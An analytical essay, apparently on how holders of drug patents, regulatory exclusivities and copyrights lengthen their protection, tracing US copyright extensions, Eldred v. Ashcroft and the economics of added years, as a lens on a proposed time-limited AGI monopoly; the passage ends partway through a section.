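# How holders of expiring exclusive rights lengthen their terms, and what this implies for a time-limited AGI monopoly

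## What a fixed term promises and how it can be lengthened

A fixed-term exclusive right makes one person or company the only lawful seller of something for a set number of years. Copyright gives authors such a right over books, music, films and software, and patents give one to inventors. Drug regulators provide a third kind of protection by refusing, for a time, to approve copies of a new medicine. Holders of these rights have found several ways to postpone the end date, or to keep rivals out after it.

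### The bargain

The usual argument for exclusive rights is that making something new costs more than copying it. Robin Feldman's *May your drug price be evergreen* (2018) cites a review of 13 studies that put the cost of developing a drug between $161 million and $1.8 billion, and a disputed estimate of about $2.5 billion from a centre at Tufts University. If a rival could copy the finished drug at once, it would charge little more than the cost of making the pills, and the developer would never earn its money back. So the state forbids copying for a fixed term, during which the holder may charge well above cost. In exchange, an inventor has to publish how the invention works, and once the term ends anyone may use it without permission or payment.

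Patents and copyrights come with the condition that they expire. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors and inventors exclusive rights only "for limited times". Thomas Jefferson wrote in an 1807 letter, which Feldman quotes, that an inventor should benefit from an invention for a certain time but that "it ought not be perpetual".

Copyright covers a particular text, recording or program. It arises without an application and, in the United States, usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A patent is a stronger right because it covers the invention itself, but it is harder to get and ends sooner, 20 years after the filing date. The inventor must convince an examiner that the invention is useful, new and not obvious.

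New drugs also need a regulator's approval. In the United States, nobody may sell one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it based on clinical trials. A generic is a copy with the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form. Its maker does not repeat the trials but shows that the copy performs like the original and relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. Biological drugs, which come from living cells, are much harder to replicate. The legal term for close copies of them is "biosimilars", and these need more testing than generics do. The generic route dates from the 1984 Hatch-Waxman Act, which Durvasula and Ouellette (2026) describe as a compromise between stronger patent rights for brand-name firms and easier entry for their imitators.

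Once copies arrive, the holder's income falls fast. The US industry's trade body, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), reports in *The Real Facts About “Evergreening”* that generics take 80% of the market for a drug within six months. A drug with sales of $6 billion a year brings in about $16 million a day, so a delay of a few weeks can pay for a lot of legal work. Hickey and Ward (2024), in *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing*, a report for the US Congress, infer that a holder who can charge more while the right lasts has a reason to make it last as long as possible.

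Some proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do, would create the same incentive. For example, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours "at least a short-term monopoly" on AGI development, so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments. The holder of such a monopoly would have reason to prolong it, and there is a long record of what copyright and patent holders have done in that position.

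### Nominal and effective term

The nominal term is the length of protection written into the law that grants the right, such as the patent's 20 years. The effective term is the time the holder sells without a competing copy, from launch until the first rival enters. The two differ a lot for drugs because companies file for patents early, often before they know whether a compound works, and the patent term runs while they test it. Feldman puts the average patent time left for a new drug at about 12 years.

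Celgene's blood-cancer drug Revlimid went through the usual sequence. The dates below come from the FDA's *Determination of Regulatory Review Period for Purposes of Patent Extension* (2007) and the *Drug Patent and Exclusivity Study Report*, in which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) traced 25 drug applications.

| Step | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Celgene files for a patent on the drug; the patent office grants it | Before the trials | Filing starts the nominal term |
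| Human trials may begin | 30 April 2000 | The patent runs, with no sales |
| Celgene applies for approval | 7 April 2005 | The patent runs, with no sales |
| The FDA approves the drug | 27 December 2005 | Celgene may launch; the effective term can start |
| The first generic goes on sale | 3 March 2022 | The effective term ends |

Trials and review took 2,069 days, more than five and a half years. Celgene asked for 1,166 of those days back as extra patent time. The rules exclude any review time from before the patent's grant. Celgene's request was almost the maximum, so the patent must have been granted before the trials began.

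Revlimid had no generic competitor for a little over 16 years after its approval, the date from which USPTO counts. USPTO found 27 listed patents on the drug, and no single one determined the length of that period. When the first generic arrived, the patents on the compound had expired. Patents on methods of treatment and on a crystalline form were still in force, but the parties had settled their lawsuits. USPTO did not examine whether the settlements restricted the generics' sales, so buyers may have waited longer than 16 years for full competition.

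Among the sampled products with generic rivals, the effective term ranged from about 3 to about 16 years. The cholesterol drug Lipitor got a generic rival in November 2011, although protection tied to its last listed patent ran to July 2016. The effective term for an extended-release version of the pain and epilepsy drug Lyrica was only three and a half years, because a generic maker persuaded a court that its tablet did not infringe patents that ran until 2027. In the University of Akron's *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited* (2024), Morris and Kresh criticize research that measures a drug's protection by the expiry of its last patent. Cases like these support their criticism, because that measure can overstate the effective term by years.

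The last patent does sometimes hold, though. Most patents on the compound and first uses of the cancer drug Imbruvica expire on 28 December 2026, but as of a 2024 USPTO report, a court order barred generic tablets until 3 September 2036.

### Six routes to longer protection

Holders can lengthen their protection in six main ways, but only two of them, a new statute and compensation for delay, move the end date of a right they already have.

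| Route | What the holder does | Nominal term | Effective term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the law | Persuades the legislature to write a longer term, which may cover existing rights too (retroactive extension) | Longer | Longer, if the product still sells |
| Claim compensation for delay | Asks for patent time lost to testing and review (patent term restoration) | Longer for the chosen patent | Longer, if that patent was what kept rivals out |
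| Obtain further rights on the same product | Patents a formulation, dose, use or device (secondary patents) | Old patent unchanged; the new one has its own term | Longer, if a copy cannot avoid the new patent |
| Use the regulator's exclusivities | Qualifies for a period in which the regulator may not accept or approve a copy | Patents unchanged; the exclusivity has its own term | Longer, if it outlasts the patents |
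| Switch users to a new version | Moves patients before copies of the old version arrive (product switching) | Unchanged for the old version | Copies of the old version may come on time and find few buyers |
| Pay rivals to wait | Settles a patent lawsuit by compensating the challenger for entering later | Unchanged | Longer than if the challenger had won |

Further patents can delay a generic even when they are weak. A brand-name company lists its patents in the Orange Book, an FDA register, and Feldman points out that the agency records them without checking whether they cover the drug. For each patent, a generic maker must then either wait for it to expire or assert that it is invalid or does not apply. If the owner sues within 45 days of hearing of the challenge, the FDA generally holds back approval for 30 months. But many later patents cause no delay. Companies were selling generic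 versions of Mirapex for Parkinson's disease in 2010 while patents on its use for restless legs were still in force, and the law allows generic makers to leave a protected use off the label. USPTO warns for this reason that a simple count of patents is a poor measure of how long a drug is safe from copies.

The regulator's exclusivities last from six months to 12 years, according to Hickey and Ward, and they apply regardless of any patents. They often overlap with patents and so add no time. Revlimid's five-year exclusivity for a new chemical ended more than 11 years before the first generic. The six-month reward for testing a drug in children, however, is added to whatever protection already exists. This is why the bar in the Imbruvica order lasts until September 2036, although the patents on the tablet's formulation end in March.

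Product switching exploits a limit on generic substitution. Generic makers advertise little and depend on laws that let pharmacists dispense a cheaper copy when a doctor prescribes the brand. But the FDA does not treat two products as equivalent if they differ in dosage form or strength. Once doctors prescribe a new once-daily tablet, pharmacists can no longer automatically substitute a copy of the old twice-daily one, even if that copy is legal to sell.

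Paying a rival makes sense for the holder because a patent challenge puts all the remaining time at risk. In 2007 a court invalidated a patent on Pfizer's heart drug Norvasc, and generics went on sale that year. A settlement removes that risk. It can also let a generic enter before the patent expires, as happened with Lipitor. This makes the settlement's effect hard to measure, because one would have to compare the agreed date with the outcome of a trial that never took place.

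### "Evergreening" and the quarrel over the word

Critics call several of these practices evergreening. Feldman defines it as "artificially extending the life of a patent or other exclusivity" by adding new protections to the product. She also describes it more briefly as extending the "protection cliff", the point at which exclusivity ends and competitors may enter. Her definition covers regulatory exclusivities as well as patents. Hickey and Ward use the word more narrowly, for the alleged practice of filing new patents on secondary features as the earlier ones expire, and they treat product switching and payments to rivals separately. *Abuse of Dominant Position, Effective Judicial Protection and Abuse of Procedure* (2025) calls even Feldman's definition partial, because companies also delay competitors by means that involve no new right.

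The drug industry's main objection is legal. The European drug makers' federation EFPIA says a patent on a later improvement can never extend the scope or term of an earlier one, and BIO calls evergreening a "false notion" for the same reason. BIO argues that if a company patents a once-daily form of a drug, generic makers may still sell the old twice-daily form. American patent law also requires an applicant who wants a second patent on an obvious variant of the first to file a terminal disclaimer, a promise that both patents will expire together and stay under one owner.

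All this is correct about the nominal term of the first patent, but it does not settle the effective term. The freedom to copy the twice-daily form is worth little if nearly every patient has moved to the once-daily one. Some later patents also cover something the original product already contains, such as the crystalline form of its ingredient, so a generic maker may be unable to copy even the original without a licence or a lawsuit.

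A second complaint is that the word "evergreening" is loaded and vague. Drug makers consider it and related terms "unfairly pejorative", as Hickey and Ward report, and prefer to speak of life-cycle management. Vernaz and colleagues, in *Patented Drug Extension Strategies on Healthcare Spending* (2013), regard that phrase as a euphemism. CPIP (2018), a research centre at George Mason University, summarised work by scholars who could find no consistent definition of evergreening. The legal scholar Erika Lietzan argues in the Cato Institute's *Evergreening Myth* (2020) that writers variously say a company has extended its patents, exclusivity, price, profits or market power, which are different things. The debate continues in IPWatchdog's *Policymakers Are Falling for a Drug-Pricing Myth* (2026), an opinion piece that warns Congress that weaker patents could deter research without making drugs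 cheaper.

The complaint about vagueness is reasonable. Dates can confirm that a product stayed free of copies for longer, but "artificially" in Feldman's definition also implies that the extra time was undeserved, which depends on what patients got for it. *Is Patent “Evergreening” Restricting Access to Medicine/Device Combination Products?* (2016) makes this part of its definition, under which a secondary patent evergreens a product when it extends exclusivity without a proportionate benefit. The paper concludes that, by this test, many of the allergy and diabetes products it studied were arguably evergreened through patents on the devices that deliver the medicine.

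## Copyright extension acts and how they were passed

Changing the law is the most direct of the six routes, because one vote can extend every right in force. The US Congress extended existing copyrights in 1831, 1909, 1976 and 1998, and in nine short acts between 1962 and 1974.

### From 14 years to life plus 70

In 1790 the first Congress gave authors 14 years, and an author still alive at the end could renew for 14 more. In *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen*, Rosen (2025) traces the later increases in the term. Schrader (1998) details the last two in *Copyright Term Extension and Music Licensing*, a report for Congress. A "work made for hire" is one that an employee creates on the job, so the company counts as its author.

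| Act | Term for new works | Effect on existing works |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 14 years, plus 14 on renewal | Covered books already in print |
| 1831 | 28 years, plus 14 on renewal | Raised to the new maximum of 42 years |
| 1909 | 28 years, plus 28 on renewal | Raised to 56 years |
| 1962 to 1974 (nine acts) | Unchanged | Expiring copyrights ran on, in the end to 31 December 1976 |
| 1976 | Author's life plus 50 years; for works made for hire, 75 years from publication or 100 from creation, whichever is shorter | Raised to 75 years |
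| 1998 | Author's life plus 70 years; for works made for hire, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter | Another 20 years, to 95 for works from before 1978 |

Every act in the table applied to existing works, and the Supreme Court relied on this pattern when it upheld the 1998 Act in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). The House committee justified this in 1976 by saying that the arguments for a longer term "apply to subsisting as well as future copyrights" (reprinted by the legal database CounselStack).

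The 1976 Act lengthened protection for a typical work by much more than the change from a maximum of 56 years to the author's life plus 50 suggests. Until 1978 owners had to apply for the renewal term, and many never did. R Street's *Guarding Against Abuse* (2014), a think-tank study that argues for shorter terms, puts the average copyright before 1976 at 32.2 years. The 1976 Act gave new works a single term with no renewal.

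### Nine temporary extensions

In 1955 Congress authorised a project to rewrite the whole of copyright law. By 1962 a longer term looked likely, but copyrights from 1906 were reaching the end of their 56 years. That September, Congress passed a stopgap extending expiring copyrights to the end of 1965. In its report, the House committee called this an "emergency measure" and left the permanent term unsettled (*Renewal Term Extensions under the 1909 Copyright Act*, in the law-school archive IP Mall).

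The original draft extended copyrights to the end of 1967. The committee cut the extension by two years to maintain the incentive to finish the revision, according to a later report in the IP Mall collection. Congress restored the two years in 1965. Seven more acts followed, five of which added one year each, according to the dates in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms*.

The revision had stalled over cable television, an issue unrelated to the length of copyright. But the pending bill gave Congress a reason to extend. In one report held by IP Mall, a committee argued that owners of expiring works should be able to enjoy "any increase in term that may be enacted". Congress also had a deadline each time, because these acts did not revive lapsed copyrights.

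The White House file on the ninth act, *Enrolled Bill S. 3976 Copyright Legislation* (1974), shows that the extension met little resistance. Copyrights on about 124,000 works were due to expire on 31 December 1974, and the Senate passed the bill 70 to 1. The bill also protected new sound recordings against piracy, and lawyers for the record industry urged President Ford to sign it before the year ended.

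A copyright from 1907 was due to expire in 1963, but the nine stopgaps and the 1976 Act together extended it to the end of 1982. Supporters did not have to win all 19 years at once in 1962, because every year or two they only had to argue that works should not lapse just before a better law arrived.

The stopgaps also explain why people count the extensions differently. Lessig (2004), in *Free Culture*, calls the 1998 Act the eleventh extension in forty years. Senator Hank Brown, who opposed an earlier version of the bill in 1996, left out the stopgaps when he spoke of extending the term "for the fourth time".

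### The road to the 1998 Act

The next push began in Europe in October 1993, when the European Union (EU) directed its members to protect works for the author's life plus 70 years by July 1995. It also told them to apply the "rule of the shorter term", under which a country protects a foreign work only as long as the work's home country does. American songs would therefore enter the public domain in Europe 20 years before European ones.

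Rosen reports that songwriters and their families began campaigning for longer copyright terms in Washington that same year. They worked through ASCAP, a society that collects royalties when businesses play music in public. Senators Hatch, Feinstein and Thompson introduced a bill in March 1995. Witnesses in favour at the Senate hearing that September included Jack Valenti, head of the film studios' trade association, and the composer Alan Menken. Bob Dylan, Don Henley, Carlos Santana and Stephen Sondheim sent statements.

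The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Term Extension Act of 1996* (1996) sets out the majority's case and Brown's dissent. The majority argued mainly from parity with Europe and from trade. American copyright industries had sold about $40 billion abroad in 1994, and the majority said a shorter term at home would cost them 20 years of European income. Brown replied that the bill would widen the gap between American and European terms for corporate works. The few EU countries that recognised corporate authorship protected those works for 70 years, and the bill would raise the American term from 75 years to 95. The majority answered that most European countries would protect such works under the life-plus-70 rule, especially films, because Europe counts a film's term from the death of the last of four main contributors.

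The parity argument was strong for songs and books by named authors but weak for the studios' films. In August 1998 Schrader told Congress it was "not certain" that American films would earn 20 more years of royalties abroad, because European and American law differed on who a film's author was.

The majority also argued that copyright should support an author and at least one generation of heirs, and that people now lived longer and had children later. Irving Berlin, who died at 101, outlived the copyright in some of his own songs, but his songs had a fixed term. A term that runs from the author's death already grows when authors live longer, so for newer works only the point about having children later supports adding years. Brown calculated that under the new rule a song by a future Berlin could stay protected for 144 years.

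Librarians opposed the bill, as did 45 law professors in a joint letter to the committee. Criticism later came from both the left and the right. Tech Insider's *Mickey Mouse Slated to Become Public Property* reports that The Washington Post and The New York Times ran editorials against the extension, and the conservative Eagle Forum (1998) called it a windfall for narrow interests.

Bars and restaurants held up the bill for a while, which none of these critics managed to do. These businesses had to buy licences from ASCAP and similar societies to play a radio for their customers. They wanted an exemption, and their allies in Congress insisted on pairing it with the longer term. In May 1996 the committee voted 12 to 6 to set aside an amendment on music licensing, 12 to 4 to reject Brown's proposal to deny the extra years to corporate owners, and 15 to 3 to approve the bill. The bill went no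 further in that Congress.

Supporters of copyright extension tried again in 1997. The House named its bill after Sonny Bono, the singer turned congressman who had died in January 1998, and passed it by voice vote that March. The bill included the restaurants' terms, among them an exemption from paying for music played on radio and television. The songwriters' societies and the restaurants then negotiated the exemption, agreeing to limit it to restaurants and bars smaller than 3,750 square feet and other businesses smaller than 2,000.

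On 7 October Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, brought the bill to the floor. He said the groups in the music deal had "all given more than they wanted to" (Congressional Record, 1998). The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote the same day, so no member had to record a vote on the final text. President Clinton signed it on 27 October.

Works published in 1923 had been about two months from entering the public domain, but the Act kept them under copyright until the end of 2018. Works from 1922 and earlier stayed in the public domain because the drafters had made clear that the Act would not revive expired rights. Outside the Beltway's *After 20-Year Delay, Works from 1923 Lose Copyright Protection* describes the resulting 20-year gap between the release of one year's works and the next.

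Libraries won a narrow concession that lets them, archives and non-profit schools copy a work for preservation or research during the last 20 years of its copyright if nobody is selling it at a reasonable price. Some members of Congress had also wanted owners to pay a fee for the extra years to fund the arts. Rappaport (1998) analysed that idea for Congress in *Copyright Term Extension*, but no member introduced a bill containing it that session.

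### What the lobbying cost

CBS News' *Copyright Extension Bill OK'd* reports that Disney's political action committee, the fund through which a company's staff give to candidates, contributed to 10 of the House bill's 13 initial sponsors and 8 of the 12 Senate sponsors. The sums were small, with $5,000 going to Howard Coble, who sponsored the House bill, and $6,000 to Hatch. Lott received $1,000 on 16 June 1998, the day he became a co-sponsor. Time Warner gave more than Disney to both chief sponsors, $7,000 to Coble and $10,000 to Hatch.

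Later accounts give much larger figures. Lessig puts Disney's campaign contributions at more than $800,000 for the 1998 election cycle, and lobbying by the record and film trade associations at more than $1.5 million. ProMarket attributes $1.5 million of lobbying in 1997 to Disney itself, so one account may have named the wrong spender. Sprigman (2002), in *The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain*, reports over $6.3 million in donations from Disney and its allies. Lessig also writes that ten House sponsors received the maximum from Disney's PAC. This conflicts with the CBS figures, in which only two received the top sum of $5,000.

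None of the larger totals separates out the money spent on the copyright term. The same Congress was writing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which set the rules for copying online, and Rosen notes that the studios put substantial effort into that bill too, so the totals are best read as upper limits on spending on the term.

Rappaport estimated that the extension would bring owners of books, music and films about $50 million a year in royalties by 2002 and $330 million a year by 2017. Even the upper limit of $6.3 million is only about an eighth of one year's royalties at the lower rate. Lessig gives the example of a poet's estate that earns $100,000 a year from poems whose copyrights are about to expire. At a 6% discount rate, 20 more years are worth $1,146,000 today, so the estate could rationally spend up to that amount to get them.

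Opponents of the extension had much less reason to spend money fighting it. Lessig estimates that only 2% of the works from the first 20 affected years still had commercial value, and millions of readers and listeners would each pay slightly more to keep those works protected. Restaurants, the only group of users with substantial money at stake, delayed the bill.

### Disney's part in it

Critics nicknamed the law the Mickey Mouse Protection Act because *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced the character, was due to enter the public domain at the start of 2004. *Steamboat Willie, Copyright Disney 1928*, by the digital-rights group EFF, gives the strongest version of the popular account, which is that Disney's lobbyists obtain a retroactive extension whenever the first Mickey cartoons near expiry.

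Disney lobbied for the 1998 Act. CBS News reported at the time that its lobbyists "led the fight" and that its chairman, Michael Eisner, discussed the bill with Lott in June, though Rosen puts the meeting in early 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Wins Big in Battle to Keep Company Icons* says Disney had begun searching internally for ways to protect the characters more than a decade before the 2003 ruling, and credits the company's Washington lobbyist with arranging the Eisner meeting.

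The same article suggests that Disney did not start the campaign. It reports that the company firmly decided to seek a new law only in 1996, once Europe's extension had given it an argument that did not sound self-interested. By then the Senate bill was a year old and the songwriters had been campaigning since 1993. Rosen's *Who Framed Mickey Mouse?* (2024) describes a coalition of composers, music publishers and other industries, led by songwriters' heirs. Disney was also not among the groups that pressed for a longer term before the 1976 Act. Rosen names the Christian Science church as perhaps the most notable of those groups.

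Rosen is sympathetic to copyright owners and thinks the Disney story serves technology companies, which is a reason to give his emphasis somewhat less weight. His chronology is harder to dismiss, because the bill's date and witness list are public record. Jennifer Jenkins, who directs Duke University's centre on the public domain and does not share his sympathies, also calls the Mickey Mouse label "oversimplified" (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Mickey Mouse Entering Public Domain (Sort Of)*).

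Disney probably mattered most at the end, when the bill's supporters needed Lott to give it floor time. No one can know whether the bill would have passed without Disney, but a version without the restaurant deal had already failed, and Disney was only one of several rich companies backing the bill.

### How harmonisation lengthens terms

Harmonisation means making different countries' laws match. In copyright, it has nearly always lengthened terms, though in principle it could shorten them as often.

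The EU's 1993 directive set the copyright term at life plus 70 years, which Germany already had, although most members gave life plus 50. The EU chose the longer term because settling on 50 would have taken years away from people who already held German rights. The directive also revived works whose copyright had run out in one member state if another still protected them. Congress refused to revive expired copyrights when it extended US terms in 1998.

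The rule of the shorter term then put pressure on countries outside the EU. It cost American owners money while American terms stayed shorter, and it let them present a longer term as a matter of fair treatment abroad. Marybeth Peters, the head of the US Copyright Office, told the Senate that life plus 70 would probably become the world standard and that the United States should not wait "until it is forced to increase the term". Brown correctly objected that the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, required only life plus 50. But Berne sets a minimum and no maximum, so changes made in the name of matching other members tend to lengthen terms.

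After extending its own copyright term, the United States wrote the longer term into trade agreements. Australia accepted a term of the author's life plus 70 years in a deal that took effect in 2005. Canada had kept life plus 50 for decades, but agreed to add 20 years in the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, and did so on 30 December 2022. Works by authors who died in 1972 would have entered the public domain in Canada two days later, but will now do so in 2043. The EU used the same method with New Zealand, which promised to move to life plus 70 by 2028 in an agreement that took effect in May 2024. In each case the longer term was one clause in a broad trade deal, so a legislature could not reject it without putting the whole deal at risk.

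The EU extended protection for sound recordings through a similar process. Under the 1993 directive, record companies and performers had 50 years of protection for a recording, separate from the copyright in the song. American recordings were protected for much longer, and the industry asked for parity. The British government asked Andrew Gowers, a former newspaper editor, to review the question, and in 2006 he advised keeping the term at 50 years. Ministers first accepted his advice, which delayed the extension by a few years, but later abandoned it. In 2008 the European Commission proposed 95 years, citing ageing performers who would lose income late in life. The EU settled on 70 years in September 2011, for new recordings and those still protected in November 2013.

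### Why Congress did not extend again

Congress did not extend the term again before the works of 1923 entered the public domain on 1 January 2019, although the earlier acts suggested that it would and many people expected it to. Sprigman predicted in 2002 that Disney and its allies would "inevitably" be back if they lost in court, and Rosen quotes a 2013 forecast that a renewed push was "almost inevitable", but that push never came. *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in 2024.

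The main copyright industries did not lobby for a longer term. Rosen attributes this to a change in their priorities. By then they were worried about free copying on platforms such as YouTube, and a few more years of copyright on films from the 1920s would not have helped with that. The 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields such platforms from liability if they remove infringing material on request. When the Copyright Office asked for comments on that protection at the end of 2015, it received more than 92,000.

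The opposition had also become stronger. In 1998 librarians' groups asked their members to telephone Congress. In January 2012 Wikipedia and other large websites blacked out their pages in protest at two anti-piracy bills, and Congress dropped both. By then technology companies had become the copyright industries' main opponents, and they were far richer. Rosen puts Disney's market value in April 2024 at just over $200 billion and that of Google's parent company at more than $2 trillion.

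The case for seeking another extension was also weaker for two other reasons. Europe had stayed at life plus 70, so American owners could no longer point to a longer foreign term. Disney also had less to lose than the Mickey Mouse story implies. It had put *Steamboat Willie* on YouTube for free in 2009, later versions of the character remain under copyright, and its trademarks last as long as it keeps using them.

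These changes all happened in the same two decades, so the evidence cannot show which was decisive. The restaurants' success in blocking the 1996 bill suggests that organised businesses with money at stake are a more effective check than public-interest arguments. But the restaurants dropped their resistance once they had their exemption, which suggests that a concession can end such opposition. The legal position has not changed since 2003, and Congress could still lengthen existing copyrights. Works from 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026. Rosen, writing in 2025, regards the length of copyright as a minor issue compared with the dispute over AI companies' use of protected works for training.

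## Whether lengthening existing copyrights can be justified

Congress can still lengthen existing copyrights because opponents of the 1998 Act lost in court. Eric Eldred published books online after their copyrights expired, and the Act kept some books from the 1920s off his website for another 20 years. He sued with other people and businesses that relied on old works, and Lessig argued their case. In *Eldred v Ashcroft* (2003), the US Supreme Court upheld the Act by seven votes to two.

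### The ruling

Eldred's side conceded that life plus 70 years was a "limited" time for new books, but objected to adding 20 years to the copyrights of existing ones. They argued that the constitutional limit is the term in force when an author obtains a copyright, and that Congress may not extend it afterwards. Otherwise, they said, Congress could keep adding 20 years so that copyrights never expired.

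Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, relied mostly on Congress's habit of including existing copyrights in each extension. Early Congresses had lengthened individual patents too. She also thought the practice fair, citing a congressman's 1831 argument that an author who sold a work a week before a new law should not do worse than one who sold a work the day after. She read "limited" to mean confined within bounds, which does not require a term to be unalterable.

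The rest of the opinion deferred to Congress, which needed only a rational reason for the extension. Ginsburg found several, including equal treatment for American authors in Europe, longer lifespans, and the hope that owners would restore and reissue old works. The Court would not second-guess such judgments, "however debatable or arguably unwise they may be".

Ginsburg gave the worry about repeated extensions little space. She wrote that neither the 1998 Act nor the acts before it had created a perpetual copyright, and she treated the nine extensions of 1962 to 1974 as temporary placeholders. Eldred's side also argued that copyright is a bargain, and that authors had given nothing new for the extra years. Her reply makes each extension a precedent for the next. Congress had always applied extensions to existing copyrights, she reasoned, so any author of the last 170 years would have understood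 the offer to include later extensions.

Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the bargain bound both sides. He wrote that it would be unfair for Congress to shorten a patent after granting it, and that people who plan to use an invention when its patent ends deserve the same protection. He also disputed the history. Oliver Evans's patent on flour milling expired in January 1805. Evans repeatedly asked Congress for more time, and in 1808 it gave him 14 more years, although anyone had been free to use the invention for three years. Between 1790 and 1875, Congress passed private acts to help the owners of about 75 patents, at least 56 of which had already expired. Stevens considered such revivals plainly unconstitutional and therefore useless as precedents. When Congress moved to a flat 17-year patent in 1861, it applied the change only to new patents. Stevens warned that the majority's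 reasoning would allow Congress to extend existing rights "ad infinitum".

Justice Breyer was willing to assume that old and new works should get the same term, but he thought the extension irrational for both. He noted that the roughly 2% of old copyrights that still earned anything brought in about $400 million a year. The extension earned the owners of the rest nothing, yet anyone who wanted to copy those works still had to find the owners and ask permission. Staff building one electronic archive on the American South spent about a dozen hours per work on permissions. Breyer also calculated that a 95-year copyright has more than 99.8% of the value of a perpetual one, which made the term economically "virtually perpetual".

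Ginsburg answered that last point by applying the same formula to earlier terms. The 1976 term gives 99.4% of the value of a perpetual copyright, the 1909 term 97.7% and the 1831 term 94.1%, so a court that struck down the 1998 Act on this ground would have to doubt the earlier Acts too. She doubted that the founders had thought "in terms of the calculator rather than the calendar". The percentage therefore fails as a constitutional test, but Breyer is still right about the economics, because years added to the end of a long term are worth almost nothing to someone deciding whether to write.

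Under the ruling, an extension must be finite and Congress must have a rational reason for it, but Congress can extend terms any number of times. The majority declined to say how long a term could be and still count as "limited Times." While the case was pending, the law professor Dennis Karjala warned in *Judicial Review of Copyright Term Extension Legislation* (2002) that leaving Congress as the sole interpreter of such limits amounts to erasing them from the Constitution. That is a little too strong, since an openly perpetual copyright would still be struck down. Congress has also not extended the term since 1998, though its reasons have been political and no court requires this restraint.

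Any time limit does little if whoever grants the right can extend it for people who already hold it, even when the founding document says the right must be "limited". Stevens's rule would have worked better because it forbids extensions for existing holders but lets the legislature choose any finite term for new ones, so a court can apply it without deciding how many years are too many.

### What the extra years are worth to an author

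Breyer took his assumptions from a brief that 17 economists had filed supporting Eldred. Five of them had won the Nobel prize, and their politics ranged from Kenneth Arrow's to Milton Friedman's. Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002) asked in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* how much the added years could encourage anyone to create something.

Their method is the ordinary one for comparing money at different dates. A dollar today can earn interest, so a dollar in the future is worth less than a dollar now. At an interest rate of r, the present value (PV) of $1 paid n years from now is

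PV = 1/(1 + r)^n

At a discount rate of 7% after inflation, a dollar due next year is worth about 93 cents today, and a dollar due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent.

Suppose an author writes a book, lives another 30 years and earns a steady $1 a year from it. Under the old term of life plus 50, the royalties last 80 years and have a present value of $14.22. The 1998 Act adds years 81 to 100, which are worth $0.047 when the author writes the book. That raises the author's return by 0.33%. For a work made for hire, the increase is 0.47%.

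The table's last column adds the owner's view at the end of the term to the economists' figures. It uses the same formula, but counts from the day before the copyright would have expired.

| Interest rate | Value at creation of years 1–80 | Value at creation of years 81–100 | Increase for the author | Value of years 81–100 on the eve of expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19.60 | $0.25 | 1.28% | $12.46 |
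| 7% | $14.22 | $0.047 | 0.33% | $10.59 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $0.004 | 0.04% | $8.51 |

The economists considered 7% realistic because royalties are so uncertain. Their assumption of steady revenue favors the case for the extension, since most works earn less as they age.

The 1998 extension could not have encouraged the creation of works that already existed. Their authors had written them under the old terms, so the economists called the extra income "simply a windfall". The economists considered two replies. The first is that today's authors will write more if they expect Congress to keep lengthening the term. But even a guarantee of perpetual copyright would add at most 0.12% to the return on a 100-year term. This also greatly weakens Ginsburg's argument that authors count on future extensions as part of what copyright offers them, because that expectation is worth almost nothing to them.

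In the other reply, Peters of the Copyright Office told Congress that income from old works can pay for new ones. The economists answered that a media company already funds every project it expects to earn more than the cost of financing it, borrowing if it has to, so a windfall would not lead it to fund more. A poor artist might use the money to create more, but only if the artist owned a copyright that was about to expire.

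The harm from extending existing copyrights, by contrast, begins at once. Owners go on charging more than the cost of a copy, so some readers who would have bought a cheap edition buy nothing. At a 7% discount rate, a loss today counts 224 times as much as the same loss 80 years from now. Anyone who wants to build on an old work must also find and pay its owner, and the owners of the oldest works are the hardest to find. A documentary maker may need dozens of permissions, and any one owner can refuse.

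### Why the pressure comes at the end of the term

At a 7% discount rate, a 20-year extension is worth about 10.6 times annual revenue on the eve of expiry. That is 224 times what the same 20 years were worth when the author wrote the book, and about three quarters of what the whole 80-year copyright was worth then. The extension's value roughly doubles every ten years as expiry approaches. The owner should be willing to pay at most 0.7 years' revenue for it with 40 years left, 2.7 years' revenue with 20 left, and 5.4 with ten left.

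Declining sales lower these figures but don't change the pattern. If revenue falls by 3.8% a year, the rate Breyer used for books, the extension is still worth about 8.2 times annual revenue to the owner of a book that is selling when its copyright is about to end. Rising revenue would make the extra years worth more.

So almost nobody has a reason to fight over years 81 to 100 when the law first sets the term, but 80 years later a few owners have a very strong reason to. This fits the campaign for the 1998 Act. Karjala points out that nobody came before Congress to ask for a longer term for new works alone. Even Liebowitz and Margolis (2004), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, the best-known reply to the economists' brief, agree on this point. They write that parties on both sides had interests in old works that were worth pursuing because nobody had to discount them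 by seventy or a hundred years.

Extensions are therefore easiest to rule out when the copyright is first granted. An author who receives 80 years of protection on condition that it never be extended gives up a third of one percent of the copyright's value at that time. The author's heirs would fight hard against the same condition later.

This depends on the first term being long, though. At the same interest rate, adding five years to a 20-year right raises its initial value by 10%, and adding 20 years to a ten-year right raises it by 77%. A promise of extra time can therefore give the holder of a short right a real incentive to invest, so the economists' argument against longer copyrights does not apply unchanged to patents or other short rights.

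### The case for the owners

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the economists treated a hard empirical question as settled, not that the 1998 Act was efficient. They make four points.

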